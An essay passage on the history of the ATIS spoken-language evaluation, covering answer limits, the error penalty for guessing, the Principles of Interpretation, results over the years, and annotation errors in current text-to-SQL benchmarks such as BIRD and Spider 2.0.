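Annotators at SRI translated each request into SQL and ran the query to produce a reference answer. A program then compared each system's answer with the reference. The groups had no common meaning representation, so they found it far easier to compare answers than interpretations. This method assumes that a system that gives the correct answer has understood the question, as Boisen and Bates state in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (1992).

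At first, a system could get around this by returning too much. Suppose that it printed this row:

| Flight | Leaves | Arrives | From | To | Meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA 152 | 9:20 | 10:15 | Boston | Chicago | Snack |

The row contains the answers to both "When does American Airlines flight 152 leave?" and "Does the 9:20 flight to Chicago serve meals?", so a system could score on both questions by returning the row, without working out what the user wanted to know.

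The organisers responded by defining a minimum answer, with the facts a reply had to include, and a maximum answer, with everything it could reasonably include. A system scored only if its reply stayed within both limits. For a question about a flight's arrival time, the minimum was the flight's identity and the time. The maximum also allowed the airline and flight number, but not the meals or fares.

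Systems could also reply "No Answer". Until 1992, the main score counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer:

weighted error = % unanswered + 2 × % wrong

This gave developers a reason to have their systems decline to answer when a guess was likely to be wrong. If *q* is the chance that a system's best guess is right, guessing adds 2(1 − *q*) to the error on average, and declining adds 1, so guessing is better only if *q* is above 50%. In 1993 DARPA's programme manager dropped the double penalty. Guessing then added 1 − *q* on average, which is never worse than declining. In *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report that most developers appeared to change their strategy and that systems then made little use of "No Answer".

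An experiment with one ATIS system suggested that the old penalty had been too high. People noticed 90% of the system's errors before making their next request. The researchers estimated that a wrong answer was only 1.25 times as bad as none, which would make guessing worthwhile whenever *q* was above 20%. This estimate suits a table of flights, where a wrong city or time is easy to see, but it would be too low for a single figure such as LUNAR's average silicon content, where users can't spot an error from the number alone.

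### The Principles of Interpretation

Boisen and Bates write that agreeing on what requests meant was one of the hardest parts of the work. They give the example "List the direct flights from Boston to Dallas that serve meals." Two systems might differ on whether a flight that stops in Chicago is direct, or whether a snack is a meal. Both could be right by their own definitions, but a program comparing their answers with a single reference would mark at least one of them wrong.

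The organisers therefore wrote a set of rules called the Principles of Interpretation, and gave it to the annotators and all the developers. These rulings come from the version of October 1994, *Interpreting ATIS Queries re the Database*:

| Expression | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Flights with meals | "snacks will count as a meal" |
| Morning | 0000 to 1200, including both end points |
| Around 4 o'clock | Within 30 minutes of 4 o'clock |
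| Red eye flight | Departure from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., with arrival from 5 a.m. to noon |
| Cheap fare | "an economy fare that is not class Y" |
| Size of an airplane | "its seating capacity" |
| "Preferably", "if possible" | These "have no force" |

Some of these rulings differ greatly from ordinary usage. Price is not part of the ruling on cheap fares, so an expensive economy ticket could count as cheap.

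The rules allowed a request to have more than one reading. "I want to go from A to B and C" had three, including a trip to C with a stop in B. If a request had between two and six reasonable readings, the annotators could supply a reference answer for each, and a system scored by matching any of them. They set aside requests with more than six as "hopelessly vague". They also excluded requests that the database could not answer or that required arithmetic beyond counting and comparing.

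By early 1993 the document was about ten pages long and drew on decisions about some 10,000 requests. It was still growing, but more slowly. In *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, Hirschman, Bates and colleagues (1993) thought it remarkable that so few pages were enough. It probably helped that all the requests were about flights. The same document would have been no use for interpreting questions about moon rocks in LUNAR or land parcels in White Plains.

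### How a noon flight changed the score

In one recording, a traveller asked, "show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on september fourth in the morning". The database had these flights to consider:

| Flight | Leaves Pittsburgh | Arrives in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| US 732 | 7:10 | 8:39 |
| US 736 | 8:40 | 10:06 |
| US 674 | 12:00 | 13:28 |

"In the morning" could describe the departure or the arrival. Under the Principles it meant the departure, unless the context showed otherwise. Morning included 12:00, so the reference answer contained all three flights. Possible replies would have scored as follows:

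| Reply | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All three flights, with their times | Correct | Within both limits |
| Only the 7:10 and the 8:40 | Wrong | The noon flight is missing |
| All three flights, with their meals | Wrong | Meals are beyond the maximum |
| "Do you want to include noon?" | Wrong | Only an answer from the database could score |

Many people would prefer the second reply. A traveller who wanted to reach Boston by lunchtime could not use a flight that landed at 13:28. Yet a developer who programmed "morning" to mean "before noon" would have lost the point.

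Another traveller made nearly the same request by asking "do you have any flights". Under the Principles, such a question normally had two readings, so a bare "yes" could score as well as a list. A system that answered only "yes" could therefore have scored higher than one that listed the two flights before noon.

The ruling on "if possible" could do more harm. If someone asked for a nonstop flight to Denver, with dinner if possible, and no nonstop flight served dinner, a travel agent would list the nonstop flights and mention that none had dinner. Under the Principles, dinner was as firm a requirement as nonstop, so the correct answer was an empty list.

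### Agreement with the rule-writers

The shared rules made the scores comparable. If two systems received the same request and only one matched the reference answer, the difference could not come from different definitions of a meal. But the score measured how well a system agreed with the people who wrote the rules, rather than with the people who wanted to fly.

A system could also score well while misinterpreting the traveller's request. "8 o'clock" might mean morning or evening, and if the context did not settle it, the annotators accepted either, so a list of morning flights could count as correct even if the traveller meant the evening. Hirschman and colleagues describe a system that misrecognizes "Tuesday" as "Wednesday". If the flights run every day, the answer is the same and counts as correct, although the traveller can see that the system has the wrong day.

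The organisers knew about this gap and accepted it deliberately. In *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus* (1992), Hirschman, Bates and colleagues write that many expressions had no single "correct" interpretation. On a question like the status of a snack, it mattered more that all the participants knew which interpretation the organisers had chosen. Each group also had a say in the definitions, through a representative on the committee that wrote the rules.

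They also chose to reward literal understanding over helpfulness. A helpful system might add information nobody had asked for, and a scoring program could not easily distinguish this from the padding that the maximum answer was meant to stop. Automatic scoring was valuable because it let the groups run large tests repeatedly without paying people to judge every reply.

If a strict reading was clearly not what the traveller had meant, the rules let annotators add the reading they thought was intended. However, the strict reading still counted as correct, and the annotators had to judge the intention from a transcript.

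After the February 1992 test, participants filed 122 challenges, and the organisers eventually changed the annotations for 125 of the 971 utterances, or 12.9%. Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues report in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* that most of the changes corrected software faults, annotation errors or bad transcriptions. Only 20, about 2% of the test, involved differences of opinion about the Principles or the use of context. This is good evidence that specialists who knew the rules could apply them consistently, but little evidence of whether travellers would have agreed with them.

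In October 1992 the organisers tried a different kind of test. People used five of the systems to solve travel problems, and human judges reviewed the sessions. The judges could mark an answer as partly correct, or a system's question as appropriate. Any two judges agreed about 90% of the time. But they still relied on the Principles to decide what was correct, and Hirschman and colleagues concluded that the next trial needed definitions that reflected "utility to the user". The trial was also too small to rank the systems, because only eight people used each one.

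### Results from year to year

Scores improved quickly at first. *The Roles of Language Processing in a Spoken Language Interface*, an overview of the programme, reports that the best systems cut their error rate to a third in less than two years. The best speech recognisers got at least one word wrong in about a quarter of the requests, but the best systems still answered about 90% correctly, because mistakes such as confusing "a" with "the" rarely change which flights a request refers to.

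The next year's results were mixed. These are the lowest error rates that any system achieved, without the double penalty for wrong answers:

| Requests | November 1992 | December 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, understandable on their own | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Spoken, dependent on earlier requests | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| All scored spoken requests | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| The same requests as typed text | 6.5% | 9.3% |

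The error rate probably rose because the test had become harder, not because the systems had got worse. The database had grown from 11 cities and 765 flights to 46 cities and 23,457 flights. Requests that depended on earlier ones, such as "which of those serve breakfast?", made up 34% of the test, up from 25%. Pallett and colleagues suggest that the Principles may also have contributed. As the committee added rules, requests that the annotators would once have excluded as unanswerable became part of the test, and some of these were hard.

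The success rate also covers only the utterances that the annotators kept. In November 1992, they excluded 328 of the 1,002 test utterances. The best system's 89% applied to the other 674, so it gave an acceptable answer to about 600 utterances, or 60% of the full set. The true rate of useful replies was probably higher, since some excluded utterances, such as "Thank you", needed no answer.

### From grammars to examples

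The ATIS recordings gave developers thousands of real requests paired with correct queries, which the builders of PLANES and LADDER had lacked. Some groups used these pairs to train programs to interpret requests, instead of writing all the rules by hand.

One method used a hidden Markov model, which gives each word a label, such as "origin" or "destination", and chooses the most probable sequence of labels. It estimates the probabilities from examples. Suppose that the model is reading "from Pittsburgh to Boston", has labelled "Pittsburgh" as part of the origin, and has reached "to". With invented figures, it might compare two options like this:

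| Label for "to" | Chance that this label comes next | Chance of the word "to" under this label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 40% | 1% | 0.004 |
| Destination | 50% | 30% | 0.15 |

The second option is about 37 times as likely, so the model starts a destination phrase and labels "Boston" as the destination, without needing a hand-written rule for the word "to". Another component then turns the labelled phrases into a query.

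Other groups tried neural networks and decision trees, but hand-built systems remained competitive. Carnegie Mellon had the lowest error rates in December 1993 with hand-built networks that described the phrases people used about flights. By then, most systems, whether hand-built or trained, could work from the phrases they recognised when they could not analyse the whole sentence. A request no longer had to fail because of a hesitation or a missing "the", either of which was enough to defeat LADDER.

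Learning from examples removed much of the work of anticipating each wording, but it required examples. The groups collected nearly 25,000 ATIS utterances in four years, and annotating them was the most expensive part of the evaluation. Moving a system to a similar subject, such as managing appointments, still took several months. The change to learned systems was also slow. In 2019, *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, by Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein, still found grammar-based systems the most powerful of those it compared, though they depended heavily on hand-written rules. The survey left out trained systems, partly because their abilities depend so heavily on their training data.

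A trained system also learns the annotators' conventions as well as the language. If every example of a request for flights "with a meal" counts flights with snacks, the system learns to include them, and its developers may never notice that someone made this choice. A convention learned from thousands of examples is harder to find than a faulty rule in LUNAR, and users are even less likely than developers to discover it.

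### Wrong answers in current benchmarks

Language models have removed most of the need to collect examples for each subject, but researchers still compare the models by checking their queries against reference queries that people wrote. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) report errors in two widely used tests, affecting 52.8% of the 498 questions in a standard subset of BIRD and 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public.

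They counted a question as faulty if it was ambiguous or if its reference query did not match the wording, the data or the facts of the subject. For one Spider question, the annotators swapped latitude and longitude, so the query searched for weather in the wrong place. One BIRD question is about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten pupils.

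The BIRD question came with a note that grades 1 to 12 "means K-12". Like an ATIS ruling, the note defines an expression, and every system can read it. But whether a snack is a meal is open to argument, while kindergarten is plainly not one of grades 1 to 12. Publishing the definition makes the test consistent, but the definition is still false, so a model that follows it gets the point and gives the user the wrong figures.

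The error rates depend partly on the auditors' judgement, especially about which questions are ambiguous. An earlier audit of the same BIRD subset found errors in only 32.3%. On the other hand, Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to find suspicious questions before SQL experts checked them, so they may have missed errors that the agent overlooked. The Spider figure is for the reference queries as of August 2025, which the benchmark's developers updated that October.

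To find out whether the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 open-source systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Other systems moved up or down by as many as nine places. With only 100 questions, small differences between systems are mostly chance, so the exact new order is not reliable. But the small sample alone does not explain the change, because the ranking on the uncorrected sample closely matched the ranking on the full set of 1,534 questions (a rank correlation of 0.85), while the ranking after correction matched the full-set ranking only weakly (0.32). These systems also predate the best models of late 2026, so 81% does not show what is now possible.

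ATIS had two safeguards that a test with one reference query per question lacks. Its annotators could accept several readings of an ambiguous request, and its participants could challenge the reference answers before the results became official. Neither gave a system credit for asking the traveller what they meant. By contrast, in SABENCH, the 2026 benchmark of office tasks, an agent given an ambiguous request passes only if it asks before changing anything.

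A question-to-SQL test could also let the model ask such questions, but someone would have to answer them. The easiest option is a simulated user that takes its replies from the reference query. If a model asked whether to count the kindergarten pupils, the reply would be yes, because the annotator had mistakenly counted them, and only the person who wanted the figures could have caught that mistake.
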